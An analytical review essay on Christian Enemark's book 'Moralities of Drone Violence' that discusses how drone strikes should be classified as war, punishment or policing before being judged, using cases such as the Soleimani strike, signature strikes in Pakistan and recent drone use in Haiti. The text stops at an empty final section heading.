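# Christian Enemark's "Moralities of Drone Violence" and the judging of drone strikes outside war

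## The book and its rule that violence be classified before it is judged

An armed drone is an aircraft that carries weapons but no crew, and its operator may be a few kilometres away or on another continent. Until 2015 only Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States had used armed drones to kill; by 2022 fourteen states had done so. Ethicists and lawyers have argued about these strikes for two decades. In *Moralities of Drone Violence* (2023), Christian Enemark says he thinks they have often failed to address each other's arguments because some had war in mind and others something closer to police work. He proposes a rule that people should decide what kind of violence a strike is before they judge whether it was just.

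The book's first case shows why it might matter to classify violence before judging it. On 3 January 2020, with President Trump's authorisation, the remote operators of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone fired two missiles at a vehicle on a quiet road near Baghdad airport. They killed Qasem Soleimani, the general who commanded the Quds Force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, along with four other Iranian officers and five members of Iraq's Popular Mobilisation Forces.

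American officials then justified the strike as both defence and punishment. The Defense Department called it a "defensive action" against a man who was "actively developing plans to attack", and in the same statement held Soleimani responsible for hundreds of past deaths. Trump said that it would "save American lives and deliver American justice". Defense Secretary Mark Esper admitted he had seen no specific evidence of a threat to American embassies, while Secretary of State Mike Pompeo insisted that the threat was imminent. Attorney General William Barr thought imminence "something of a red herring", and Trump tweeted that it didn't matter, given Soleimani's "horrible past". These reasons don't support each other, because defence requires an attack that is still to come, while punishment requires a crime already committed and, ordinarily, a trial.

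The strike was the central case in Agnès Callamard's *Use of armed drones for targeted killings* (2020), a report to the UN Human Rights Council. Callamard, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, noted that it was the first time a state had used an armed drone against a high-level official of another state on the territory of a third. She had difficulty determining whether there had been a war, and so whether the law of war applied. Under the "first shot" doctrine, a single use of force by one state against another starts an international armed conflict, however brief. Other authorities require sustained fighting. Neither the US nor Iran had said it was at war, and after the strike the US administration declared that it was "not currently engaged in any use of force against Iran". Callamard observed that if the strike itself began a war, the battlefield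 was one convoy and the road around it, in a country whose people did not know that a war had started.

She therefore doubted that the law of war was the best "fit", and held that human rights law remained the applicable framework. She found the killing arbitrary under that law because the planners had acted with premeditation and without considering alternatives, the government had offered only vague information about an imminent threat, and nobody had assessed whether each of the nine companions posed one. Pompeo called her conclusions "spurious" and the strike an act of self-defence, according to the United States Institute of Peace page *UN: Soleimani Killing "Unlawful"*. But Callamard had conceded that the case raised "genuine uncertainty".

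One of Callamard's objections to the first-shot doctrine was that it could turn every soldier in the world into a legitimate target. Petra Rešlová, in *Iran, The Targeted Killing of General Soleimani*, which reprints part of the report for law students, asks why that should be a problem if soldiers become legitimate targets anyway once a state decides to attack their country. It's a fair question, and the answer depends on the classification, because the consequence that alarms Callamard is the normal rule in a war.

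### The book and its four concepts

Enemark is professor of international relations at the University of Southampton and has worked on arms control, international security and the ethics of war. The book came out of DRONETHICS, a European Research Council-funded project that aimed to develop a framework for governing drone violence. Edinburgh University Press published the book open access in February 2023.

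The book defines an armed drone narrowly, as a reusable aircraft with no human operator on board that carries at least one weapon and the sensors and communications for directing it. This excludes vehicles on land and at sea, unarmed drones that find targets for other weapons, and "kamikaze" or one-way attack drones, which crash into their targets. A hobby drone that drops a grenade and flies home therefore counts, but not if it is flown into a trench with the grenade aboard. Enemark limits the definition in this way to keep the inquiry coherent. He accepts that the excluded weapons also deserve ethical attention, and many of the arguments about distance and safety seem to apply to them too.

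He then sorts drone violence under four concepts. Two of them, warfare and violent law enforcement (which includes punishment as well as policing), are competing frames. Each has its own rules about who may be killed, so how a strike is classified decides how it is judged. Enemark's own words for these frames are "concept" and "paradigm". The other two concepts are "tele-intimate" violence, in which an operator kills from afar after watching the victim closely through the drone's camera, and "devolved" violence, in which artificial intelligence performs functions that humans used to perform. These two can apply together, and alongside either of the competing frames, so a single strike in a war could be both tele-intimate and partly devolved. Enemark also considers a further category, "force short of war", but rejects it.

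### What war permits and the right to life forbids

The morality of war consists of the Just War principles, which thinkers have developed over many centuries. Part of it, *jus ad bellum*, concerns the decision to fight. On Enemark's list, a state must have a just cause, meaning the defence of itself or of others, and must act on proper authority, with a reasonable prospect of success, and as a last resort. The war must also not do damage out of proportion to the injury it answers. He judges that expelling Iraq's army from Kuwait in 1991 was proportionate, but that going on to invade and occupy Iraq would not have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* adds right intention, meaning that the state must really be pursuing its just cause and not using it as cover.

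The remaining principles, *jus in bello*, govern how a war is fought. Under the principle of discrimination, fighters may target combatants and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, but not other civilians. The harm they expect to cause civilians must also not be excessive relative to the military benefit they expect. On the orthodox view, these rules apply to each side whether or not its cause is just. A soldier who follows them does no wrong merely by fighting for an aggressor, and having a just cause does not permit a soldier to do more than the rules allow.

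Outside war, moral judgment starts from the right to life, which is every person's presumptive claim not to be killed arbitrarily. A state that kills must justify the killing by what the particular person is doing or has done. In war, a person's status as a combatant can be enough to justify killing them.

Soleimani's case shows how the same strike is judged differently inside and outside an armed conflict. Callamard accepted that Soleimani and his companions had military status and could have been legitimate targets in an armed conflict. It would not have mattered then that he was only driving away from an airport. Outside an armed conflict, his rank was not enough to justify the strike, which required an actual, imminent threat to life.

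### Classify, then judge

Enemark wants violence classified before it is judged. The procedure begins with a description that nobody need dispute, such as that a drone's operators fired on a vehicle and killed the people in it. The next step is to decide whether this was an act of war, based on features of the violence and not on what the government called it. War is public and political, for instance, and it is a contest between opponents, from which Enemark derives a test of mutual physical risk. If the strike was an act of war, the Just War principles apply, and it may still have been unjust. If it was law enforcement, the state cannot appeal to those principles and has to justify the strike under the stricter morality of policing or punishment.

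A government can't skip classifying its violence by promising to respect the Just War principles, because obeying the rules of war, however scrupulously, is no evidence that a war exists. Enemark says that relying on such a promise would put the moral cart before the conceptual horse.

The opposite error is to choose a description because of the verdict it delivers. Iraq's prime minister called the Soleimani strike an "assassination". For Enemark, using this word condemns a killing without classifying it, because people generally agree that assassination is and should be illegal, so nobody can argue for a good one. Calling a killing "war" can instead make it seem more respectable, because there can be just wars. Refusing to call violence war can also be a way to condemn it. Jean Baudrillard claimed that the Gulf War of 1991, with its overwhelming American air power, "did not take place",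 and the historian Avi Shlaim described Israel's 2008–09 operation in Gaza as a one-sided massacre and not a war. Enemark would have had both call the violence war and then, if they wished, call the war unjust.

His basic term is "violence" for the same reason. Some philosophers define violence as illegitimate, so that a justified killing would not count as violence. Enemark rejects this usage. In his sense, a police officer who shoots a gunman in the act of murder has used violence, and whether the officer is to blame is still an open question.

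This seems right as a discipline for debate, but it's less clear that anyone can classify violence without making some moral judgements. Callamard's reasons for choosing human rights law were partly factual (neither state thought it was at war), but she also argued that, when the nature of a conflict is hard to establish, applying human rights law is the more reasonable way to protect both targets and bystanders. That argument appeals to consequences before the violence has been classified, which Enemark's rule forbids. Yet where the facts leave the classification open, someone has to choose a default, and it would be odd to ignore what happens to people if the choice is wrong.

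Classifying a drone strike as war does not always loosen the restraints on it. Callamard pointed out that the United States denies that its human rights obligations apply abroad, so it might recognise no legal limits at all if the law of war did not apply either. She also held that human rights law continues to apply in armed conflict, and that a killing is lawful only if it satisfies every body of law that applies to it. Enemark is writing about morality, which he says extends beyond law, but his choice between war and law enforcement is starker than the one the lawyers face.

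### Whether killing has one morality or several

The rule would lose much of its point if the same moral principles governed killing everywhere. The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that they do. In a 2011 summary of his book *Killing in War*, he describes war as "morally continuous with other, lesser forms of conflict". Enemark illustrates the view with a street robbery. The robber is in the wrong and may not use force. The pedestrian may resist, and a passing police officer may use force on the pedestrian's behalf. On this view, permission to use force depends on who is in the right, whether or not the parties wear uniforms.

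On the orthodox view, soldiers may kill each other because each has become dangerous and so lost the right not to be attacked. McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, answers that being dangerous isn't enough to remove that right. The victim of an unprovoked attack who fights back becomes dangerous to the attacker, but hardly anyone thinks the attacker thereby gains a right to kill in self-defence. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the most influential modern defence of the orthodox view, himself says that a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for his gun is guilty of murder. Walzer also grants that aggression is a crime, but he distinguishes the aggressor's soldier from the robber because states conscript, deceive and pressure people into fighting. McMahan replies that this may excuse the soldier from blame but doesn't make the killing permissible.

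On this view, a strike should be judged by whether the person targeted is morally responsible for an unjust threat, and whether killing that person is necessary and proportionate. Calling the strike an act of war doesn't make it any more permissible. This standard isn't always more restrictive, though, since McMahan thinks some civilians can in principle be liable to attack. His example is the United Fruit Company executives who persuaded the Eisenhower administration to organise the 1954 coup in Guatemala. He adds that attacking civilians will very rarely be justified in practice.

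Enemark replies that it is much harder to establish who is in the right in war, where each side claims to be just and there is seldom time to settle the matter while people are dying. He adopts Walzer's view that war is "a coercively collectivizing enterprise", which makes it impossible to consider each person's moral standing. Enemark concludes that it is "more useful" to treat war and peace as separate paradigms and hold soldiers and police to different standards.

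As the word "useful" suggests, Enemark's reply is entirely about the difficulty of applying McMahan's principles, which McMahan had granted years before. McMahan distinguishes the "deep" morality of war from the laws of war, and wants the laws to stay neutral between the two sides because most combatants believe that their cause is just. He says that punishing soldiers merely for taking part in an unjust war would be disastrous, because no court could give a whole army fair trials, victors would take revenge in the name of justice, and frightened soldiers would be slower to surrender. *Lesser Evil and Responsibility*, a commentary on his work, quotes him as saying that war "merely complicates the application" of universal moral principles. Enemark describes the complication very well but doesn't show that the principles change.

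Showing this would require a feature of war that changes what people owe one another, not only what they can find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists features that other defenders of the orthodox view have proposed, including the scale of the conflict, the political interests at stake and the fact that the parties are organised groups. Many of these philosophers accept Walzer's conclusions but reject his arguments for them. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, judges that McMahan's school has "radically undermined" Walzer's defence. The orthodox position may well be sound, but Enemark rests it on the arguments for it that have held up least well.

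Walzer's argument is also awkward to apply to drones. It is persuasive because soldiers on a battlefield face masses of strangers and can't tell the willing volunteer from the frightened conscript. The operators who killed Soleimani were after one man, whose name, rank and record their government knew. If attention to a person's moral standing is ever possible in war, it ought to be possible there. Enemark could fairly answer that knowing who a man is doesn't settle whether his side is in the right. He would then keep the problem of rival claims to justice, but give up much of the appeal to war's collectivising nature.

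Mark Neocleous objects instead to the assumption that war and policing are separable. Enemark quotes his call for a theory in which "war and police are always already together", and Holmqvist (2015) describes his position in nearly the same words. By "police" Neocleous means the state's general work of administering populations and keeping order, of which enforcing criminal law is only one part, and he thinks air power has always been part of that work. His *Police power, all the way to heaven* treats the no-fly zone as a form of international police power.

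Enemark mentions this objection in an endnote and doesn't argue with it. He could concede part of it. Even if states have always used aircraft to keep order, it remains an open question whether a particular person on the ground was a combatant, and the answer still affects whether the killing was permissible. The objection is a more serious problem for classifying strikes. If one strike can be both an act of war and a way of imposing order, it may have no single correct classification, and officials will be free to give whichever suits them, or both, as they did in January 2020. Enemark could best reply that this freedom is a reason to keep the categories apart. Without a line between war and law enforcement, nobody could accuse a state of claiming the permissions of war where there was no war.

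## War, punishment and policing: what each frame permits

Enemark distinguishes war from law enforcement mainly by who is in danger. A drone operator in New Mexico doesn't obviously meet his test of mutual risk.

### Mutual risk

The test rests on the idea of war as a contest, which comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War* (1832). He compared war to a match between two wrestlers, each trying to make the other submit, and thought that a living power acting on "an inanimate mass" would not be making war. In 2002 the legal scholar Paul Kahn, who thinks of war as "reciprocal acts of self-sacrifice", applied a similar idea to modern air power. He argued that if one side runs no risk, its violence isn't war, and that "riskless warfare" is a paradox.

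Enemark thinks it is too strict to say that violence counts as war only if opposing fighters directly threaten each other. That requirement suits a private duel, but war is fought by political communities, and many modern military practices would fail it. He requires only that people on both sides face some physical danger while the violence goes on. A bomber crew can therefore be at war even if they fly too high for the enemy to reach, because their aircraft could crash, and so can a submarine crew launching missiles, because they could drown.

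An operator in a ground station can't crash or drown, but some are still in danger because they fly short-range drones near the fighting or because an enemy with long-range missiles could hit their base. The hard case is the operator whom no enemy can reach. Defenders of drones often point to colleagues who do run risks, such as the crews who launch the aircraft from bases abroad and the spies who find the targets, but Enemark replies that those people don't do the killing. In his view, an operator can share danger vicariously if troops or civilians with whom the operator can sympathise are at risk on the ground, and if the strike relieves an immediate danger to them. Someone in New Mexico who fires on gunmen surrounding a friendly patrol in Afghanistan would meet both conditions.

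The argument here depends almost entirely on the second condition. An operator who felt nothing for the patrol would surely still be fighting a war. The dangers of crashing and drowning have little to do with Clausewitz's comparison of war to wrestling, since they needn't come from an opponent, as when a bomber crashes on a training flight.

Suppose that two states are plainly at war, and one of them uses a drone to kill an enemy general 500 kilometres behind the front, who is planning an offensive for next month. Most people would call this an ordinary act of war. Enemark might not, because the strike relieves no immediate danger and he thinks that strikes on people "far from any fighting", unlike air support for ground troops, may not be war. Yet a pilot who bombed the same headquarters would pass his test, because the pilot could crash. Whether the general was a legitimate target can't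 depend on whether there was anyone in the aircraft that killed him.

Enemark doesn't hold to this result. Later in the same chapter he applies the rules of war to a strike on an insurgent who has gone home to his family. He could make the two passages consistent by looking for mutual risk in the conflict as a whole rather than in each strike. The general's army is endangering soldiers at the front, so killing him would then count as war. This test seems better but is more permissive, because a government could present a strike anywhere as part of a war it is fighting somewhere else. Much would depend on whether the person killed really belonged to the enemy's forces in that war.

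### Stricter standards for drone warfare

In war, the Just War principles apply, and Enemark thinks drones make some of them harder to keep. A government may resort to war too readily when it can send aircraft without crews. In 2011 President Obama sent armed drones to Libya without asking Congress, arguing that escalation was unlikely with no American personnel deployed. Enemark objects that Congress lost its chance to consent to the risk that Obama was wrong. But losing a drone may provoke a government less than losing a pilot. In 2019 President Trump planned to retaliate for the loss of an American drone with a strike on Iran that might have killed 150 people. He called it off, explaining that there had been no "man or woman in the drone".

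During the fighting, a drone's great advantage is that it gives its crew time to look. A member of a British crew described watching a man dig behind a building before sunrise. A soldier nearby suspected he was planting a bomb and sought permission for a strike, but the crew disagreed, watched for an hour and saw that he was sowing seed. But this care isn't guaranteed. In August 2021, an American drone strike killed a misidentified aid worker and nine members of his family at their home in Kabul.

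Enemark concludes that drone users should meet higher standards than other fighters because they can see more, can learn from recordings of past strikes and, when operating from a distance, don't have to weigh their own safety against that of civilians. One of his two proposals is that drone users voluntarily follow guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross and spare anyone they can clearly see doing only political, administrative or other non-combat work. This would protect a man who raises money for an insurgency, even by crime, but never takes up arms. Enemark admits that the proposal could make the enemy harder to defeat, but expects that operators would kill fewer civilians by mistake.

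The other proposal widens what counts as harm to civilians. Commanders usually count deaths and injuries, but Enemark would have them count the loss of a caregiver as well, because an operator who repeatedly watches a fighter go home can see that children depend on him. The military value of killing the fighter would then have to outweigh the children's loss too. Enemark doubts that anyone could predict survivors' psychological injuries accurately enough to count them in the same way.

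A child loses just as much, however, when artillery kills a father whom nobody has filmed. If only observed families count, a commander has a reason not to watch the house. Enemark could answer that people are responsible for the harms they can foresee, but every artillery officer knows that many soldiers have children. His argument seems to support counting this harm in all wars, with more weight where the evidence is better. His choice of case is also awkward, because the strict version of the mutual-risk test would place a fighter at home with his family outside war.

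### Punishment without trial

In October 2000, suicide bombers in a boat killed seventeen American sailors aboard the USS *Cole* in the Yemeni port of Aden. A federal grand jury indicted Jamal al-Badawi in 2003 on fifty terrorism counts, and the State Department offered up to five million dollars for information leading to his arrest. In January 2019, an American drone killed him as he drove alone through Yemen's Ma'rib region. Trump tweeted that the military had "delivered justice". Enemark thinks this was probably a "personality strike", one intended to kill a named individual. He adds that the United States was not then a party to an armed conflict in Yemen and that apparently no court had approved the killing.

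The US government discussed killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen, for well over a year before killing him in Yemen in September 2011. His father had time to ask a judge for an injunction, which the judge refused. "Most Wanted" posters of al-Awlaki hung in every ground control station at the New Mexico air base where a drone squadron worked. Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, had explained al-Awlaki's place on a "terrorist list" by linking him to past attacks, including the 2009 attempt to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit.

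Enemark calls such killings "wild justice", a term he takes from *Revenge versus Legality* (2010) by Katherine Maynard and colleagues, for punishment carried out in a spirit of revenge and without the restraints of law. He connects it with the lawmen of the American frontier, *Dirty Harry*, and President George W. Bush's talk of a "Wanted, Dead or Alive" poster just after the attacks of September 2001. These connections are suggestive but don't show what any particular strike was for. Enemark warns against making too much of them, and recalls that the United States insisted on trials for Nazi leaders when Stalin and the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, favoured killing them without trial.

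Under Obama, the process for choosing targets was deliberate. In 2012 the *New York Times* described weekly videoconferences in which more than 100 national security officials went through suspects' biographies, challenged one another's evidence and recommended whom to kill next. Analysts kept the files up to date, and staff who hadn't gathered the information reviewed it. A committee under the president then voted on whom to strike, where and when. Enemark therefore calls the strikes "administrative executions" rather than summary ones. He objects that the executive branch, however careful, acted as prosecutor, jury, judge and executioner.

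The Obama administration denied that its drone strikes were punishment. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in 2012 that the strikes were "not about punishing terrorists for past crimes", and Obama said in 2013 that they answered a "continuing and imminent threat". Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, had reportedly developed the idea behind that phrase. He compared the government to a battered spouse who, after a pattern of abuse, need not wait for the next raised hand before acting in self-defence. But Koh had also said, when an interviewer asked how to deliver justice to the enemy, that trials could do it and "Drones also deliver".

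Enemark takes the word "continuing" as a sign that past actions were at issue. That doesn't make a strike punitive, because past attacks are also evidence that someone will attack again, and Koh's comparison concerns self-defence. The elaborate reviews don't prove that strikes are punitive either, since a careful military staff would also check its files. Better evidence of punishment is Koh's remark about justice, Trump's tweet, and the eighteen years between the attack on the *Cole* and al-Badawi's death.

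The case against these killings doesn't depend on whether they were meant to punish or to prevent attacks. If they were punishments, they were imposed without trial. If they were meant to prevent attacks outside war, the standards of policing apply. Those standards require an immediate threat, and a threat that officials could discuss for over a year was hardly immediate.

Obama raised one possible remedy in 2013, a special court to authorise lethal action. Some scholars have supported a "drone court" that could try an absent suspect. Critics object that judges can't decide in the time a strike allows. Enemark answers that a court would only need to decide whether someone may be targeted, not when to strike, and al-Awlaki's case left plenty of time for that. He is more worried about fairness. The trial would have to be public, so that the accused could surrender and attend. An absent defendant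 would need proper representation, perhaps with a secure line to the lawyer in court, and the judge would have to be satisfied that capture was infeasible, not merely inconvenient.

Enemark thinks an explosive missile could be an impermissible means of execution, even after a fair trial, because it puts innocent people nearby at too much risk. This objection is narrower than it looks, because Al-Badawi was alone in his car and American forces have a version of the Hellfire missile, the R9X, with long blades and no explosive warhead. A drone crew could still kill the wrong person, a danger Enemark raises about the R9X in his chapter on war. That danger is greater than in an ordinary execution, where the convict is already in custody, because the crew has to recognise him from the air.

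### Police at a distance

Police may use lethal force only to protect life, and Enemark tests armed police drones against three principles. *Necessity* means that no less harmful method would work, that officers use no more force than they need, and that the danger is a matter of "seconds, not hours". *Proportionality* means that the harm to the suspect and bystanders must not be excessive relative to the threat. *Precaution* requires commanders, when planning an operation, to make death and injury less likely through training, warnings and medical help. A soldier in war may shoot an enemy without warning and may endanger civilians to a considerable extent, but police generally may do neither.

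An officer who works through a drone doesn't need to defend themselves. That could make force less likely, since frightened officers sometimes shoot people who were only reaching for a phone. In Northern Ireland the police used far less force once they had body-length shields and fireproof overalls. But the remote officer sees only what the camera shows, and can't take hold of someone's arm or accept a surrender on the spot. Enemark assumes that force from a drone would have to begin with tasers, rubber bullets or chemical sprays, even where a push would have been enough.

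Enemark's clearest case for a police drone is a lone sniper in a tall building, firing on a crowd below. The threat to life is severe and continuing, and there are no bystanders beside the sniper who could be hit. A hostage-taker may be just as dangerous, but a shot from a drone could kill the hostages, while an officer at the scene could negotiate and perhaps avoid shooting. He also prefers an officer on the spot when a suspected suicide bomber is in a crowd, who can study the suspect's behaviour up close and fire at point-blank range if necessary.

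Enemark thinks drones are a poor way to control a violent crowd, even if they use tear gas instead of bullets. The gas affects everyone beneath it and could start a stampede. People may also doubt that the force is necessary if they see no officers who need protection, and may grow angrier because they can't fight back. This last point is conjecture, but it is reasonable to consider before buying the equipment.

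NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026) describes a gentler use of a drone than Enemark had in mind. Sheriff's deputies in Sacramento, California, taped a magnet to a drone, flew it up to a man barricaded in a garage and lifted a large knife out of his hand. They then found him in an altered state of consciousness, not waiting in ambush. The drone carried no weapon, but the case supports Enemark's view that officers who are out of danger can be patient. It also weakens his assumption that a remote officer's least forceful option must be something like a taser.

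When Enemark wrote, there were no reports of any police force using an armed drone violently. There are now such reports from Haiti, if "armed drone" is taken in its everyday sense. A government task force has attacked criminal gangs there with explosive drones since March 2025, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). The task force consists of some Haitian police and nearly 200 contractors from Vectus Global, a private military company. Reuters (2026) reported that Human Rights Watch had counted over 1,200 dead, including 43 adult civilians and 17 children. These drones explode on their targets, so they fall outside Enemark's definition, but the same three principles apply to them.

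On the available evidence, many of the strikes fail the test of necessity. Human Rights Watch studied videos of attacks on people, some of them armed, and found none who seemed to pose an imminent threat to life, according to Peoples Dispatch's *Over 1200 killed in drone strikes in Haiti* (2026). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called most of the strikes "likely unlawful" under human rights law, as Farge reported for Reuters. The gangs hold large areas, and in one rural district they killed 164 civilians in two months of 2026, so a strike might protect people in danger. That alone doesn't make this a war, because a police officer who shoots a sniper also protects people in danger. Mutual risk can't separate war from policing without Enemark's other condition, that war be political, and violence for purely criminal ends doesn't meet it.

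### One strike in three frames

Suppose officials blame a man for a bombing three years ago and suspect him of planning another. An armed drone is overhead as he sits outside a café in a foreign town, far from any battlefield, with eight other people nearby.

If he belongs to an enemy force in a real war, his status can make him a target. Nobody has to warn him or try to arrest him, and the deaths of some of the eight might be permissible if the military benefit were large enough. Under Enemark's higher standards, the operators couldn't target him if he only raised money, and they would have to count the loss to any children in his care. On the strict version of mutual risk, though, they couldn't claim the permissions of war, because the strike wouldn't protect anyone from immediate danger.

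As punishment, the strike would have to be for what he did three years ago, and the officials can't decide for themselves what that was. They would need a fair public trial, a death sentence and a judge's finding that nobody could capture him. Even then, they couldn't use an explosive missile because of the eight people around him.

Under the rules of policing, the old bombing matters only as evidence of what the suspect may do next. He is suspected of planning an attack, but none is seconds away, so he should be arrested, presumably by the local police. If he reached for a detonator, lethal force could become necessary, but a missile might kill the people it was supposed to save.

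The American strikes on alleged drug-smuggling boats have since raised the same problem of classification. They began in early September 2025, in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific (Ceder and Sullivan, 2025, *A list of US military strikes against alleged drug-carrying vessels*). *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) counts at least 249 people killed and at least 81 vessels destroyed by 1 December 2026. Washington says it wants to curb the flow of drugs, which sounds like law enforcement, but the Trump administration calls its targets "narcoterrorists" (CBS News, *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean*). *The U.S. Has Now Killed More Than 200 People* (Turse, 2025) counts the dead as civilians, but that word also belongs to the vocabulary of war, since outside war there are no combatants to contrast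 with civilians. Enemark's book appeared before these strikes. By its criteria, smuggling for profit would not be war, whatever aircraft the military used, and killing a crew would be permissible only if they posed an immediate threat to life, which carrying drugs doesn't by itself do.

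## Strikes that fit neither war nor law enforcement

Between 2004 and 2017, the CIA repeatedly flew armed drones over the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a region of north-western Pakistan on the Afghan border. In Enemark's view, the United States was neither at war there nor enforcing Pakistan's criminal law. In his fourth chapter, he asks what to call such violence and whether it could ever be just.

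### Killing by pattern of behaviour

The American programme of targeted killing began in Yemen in November 2002 and reached Pakistan on 18 June 2004. The geographer Derek Gregory (2016) recounts in *Dirty dancing* that it first targeted al-Qaeda's leaders, then Taliban commanders, drug traffickers with supposed links to the Taliban, and even ordinary foot soldiers. The United States also began to kill people for showing a suspicious "pattern of life", without knowing their names. These attacks became known as signature strikes.

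A signature is behaviour that analysts take as a sign of a terrorist threat. Examples from officials' public statements include planning attacks, transporting weapons, handling explosives and "consorting with known militants". Analysts reportedly looked for such signs in aerial footage, in metadata from phones and computers, and in callers' voices, which they could compare with thousands of stored samples. Handling explosives is much stronger evidence of a threat than consorting with militants, which a militant's cousin or shopkeeper might do.

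The purpose of the strikes was to disrupt armed groups, whose members have less time to recruit, train and plan attacks on Americans if they must keep hiding from drones. By this reasoning, a strike could succeed even if the person it killed had no attack under way, and the campaign had no obvious end point.

### Self-defence without war

In March 2010 Harold Koh argued that a state can use force in self-defence without being in an armed conflict, and that a state engaged in "legitimate self-defense" need not give its targets legal process before killing them. President Obama's executive order of July 2016 followed the same reasoning, describing civilian casualties as "at times unavoidable" both in armed conflict and when a state exercises its right of self-defence.

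Enemark calls this "self-defence targeting" and objects that it treats two separate questions as one. A state's right of self-defence bears on whether it may use force on another state's territory, but doesn't show that a particular person there has lost the right to life. If Pakistan couldn't stop a group from attacking Americans, that might justify sending a drone across the border, but the crew would still need a reason to kill one man rather than his neighbour. Two months after Koh's speech, Philip Alston, who then held Callamard's UN post, warned of a "highly problematic blurring" of the legal frameworks.

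In mid-2016 the US Director of National Intelligence reported that the government had carried out 473 counterterrorism strikes "outside areas of active hostilities" over seven years. The government estimated that they had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 "combatants" and between 64 and 116 "non-combatants". That is about five "combatants" per strike, and one "non-combatant" for every four to seven strikes. The figures are not limited to Pakistan or to signature strikes.

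Enemark has doubts about the numbers, but he objects mainly to the categories, which apply only in war. He suspects the government used them to claim that it was allowed, as in war, to kill some bystanders unintentionally, while admitting that the strikes took place away from the fighting.

The suspicion is reasonable, but the official wording doesn't contradict itself. A general 500 kilometres behind the front is still a combatant, even though he is outside any area of active hostilities. Officials could have said that they were at war with al-Qaeda wherever its members were, and Koh allowed for this in his speech by mentioning armed conflict as well as self-defence. Officials would then have had to show that the dead belonged to an enemy force in a real war. This is hardest for signature strikes, because the officials who approved them didn't know who the targets were.

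### Force short of war

Some philosophers think there is a third kind of legitimate force that needs its own rules. Michael Walzer suggested the idea in a preface to the 2006 edition of *Just and Unjust Wars*, where his main example was the embargo and no-fly zones that had contained Saddam Hussein's Iraq. He called the ethics of such force *jus ad vim*, from the Latin for force, and advocates of the idea call the force itself *vim*.

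Christian Braun recounts in *Limited Force and the Fight for the Just War Tradition* (2023) that Walzer also imagined an American missile strike on suspected terrorists in Yemen happening in other places. In Afghanistan, where there was a war, the Americans could have killed the men without warning. In Philadelphia, the police would have had to try to arrest them. Yemen fell between the two because its government was too weak to enforce the law. Walzer would have preferred some kind of international policing there, but thought killing could be justified if that failed.

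The best argument for vim is that its rules would be stricter than those of war. Shannon Ford, in *Jus ad Vim and the Just Use of Lethal Force-Short-of-War* (2013), suggests allowing no foreseeable deaths of bystanders, or only as many as people would accept in an ordinary police operation. He would also require better evidence that the target is a threat, and proof in each case that arrest was impossible or too risky. Daniel Brunstetter, in *Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force* (2021), accepts more reasons for using limited force than for going to war, but would let states target only people who pose an active threat. He would also require states to consider how likely the force is to escalate into war.

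Signature strikes would be hard to justify under these rules, since a pattern of behaviour is weak evidence that someone is a threat. Vim's advocates do not excuse the drone campaigns. Brunstetter (2016) finds "something deeply troubling" in the government's use of just-war language to defend targeted killing, and Enemark makes a similar complaint.

Ford argues against the simpler approach of applying the rules of policing whenever there is no war. In Ford's view, a conflict can fail the criteria for war without meeting those for policing, and police methods don't work against people who plot murder beyond the reach of any police force. In *Daniel R Brunstetter*, a review of Brunstetter's book, Christopher Finlay (2023) finds the case for such "intermediate zones" compelling. For example, law enforcement may have failed in part of a country because rebel groups control it, while the violence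 falls short of war.

In *The enduring problem of 'grey' drone violence*, the article that became his fourth chapter, Enemark (2021) objects that advocates of vim, or force short of war, distinguish it from war only by size. They compare it with "full-scale" or "large-scale" war, and so never explain how to tell it from a very small war. He adds that violence that seems small to the state sending the drones may seem large to the people underneath them.

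This isn't quite fair to Ford, who defines "force-short-of-war" by the context of an act rather than its nature. He defines it as intentional killing by the military of a political community that is not at war. He thinks al-Qaeda isn't a political community, so its attacks differ from war in kind, however many people they kill. But his account of war also depends on scale, because he borrows a definition from the philosopher Brian Orend that requires widespread fighting with a "heavy quantum of force".

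Ford's definition has another fault, which Enemark doesn't mention. It requires the person killed to be a culpable and unjust threat, so a signature strike that killed a harmless man would fall outside the definition and couldn't count as an unjust use of vim.

Enemark's chapter cites Brunstetter's earlier work but not his 2021 book, which distinguishes limited force from war by more than size. In its chapter abstracts, Brunstetter writes that limited force differs from war in "scope, strategic purpose, and ethical challenges". Purpose doesn't clearly separate the two. Limited force is supposed to contain a threat or restore a little order without winning a decisive victory, but wars can also have modest aims, such as expelling Iraq's army from Kuwait. Brunstetter also says that limited force is "categorically different" from war because it avoids war's "large-scale destruction and unpredictability",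 which is mostly a difference in size.

Braun, who draws heavily on Brunstetter's book, concedes that separating war from limited force is "not at all straightforward". To distinguish them, he relies on magnitude, duration and the intention to avoid a large war. He finds vim useful as a name for a moral problem but thinks that a separate set of principles for it is redundant. Neither he, Ford nor Brunstetter seems to have responded in print since 2023 to Enemark's objection about definition. Braun does answer Enemark's older complaint that drones bring about a "permanent or perpetual force", saying that the goal of any just war must be a just peace.

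The missing definition is a weakness, though perhaps not a fatal one. Lawyers decide whether there is an armed conflict partly by how intense the fighting is, and the law of war remains in use even though that threshold is vague. The missing definition would matter more if states made vim part of international law, as Lefante (2023) proposes in a note on armed drones, because governments could then choose whichever category suited them.

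A different worry is that stricter rules might prolong the violence. Braun's review essay *But Is It Good Enough?* (2022) discusses Brunstetter's book alongside Samuel Moyn's *Humane*, which argues that efforts to make war less cruel have distracted people from ending it. A drone campaign that killed fewer bystanders could last longer because fewer people would object.

### Terrorism and empire

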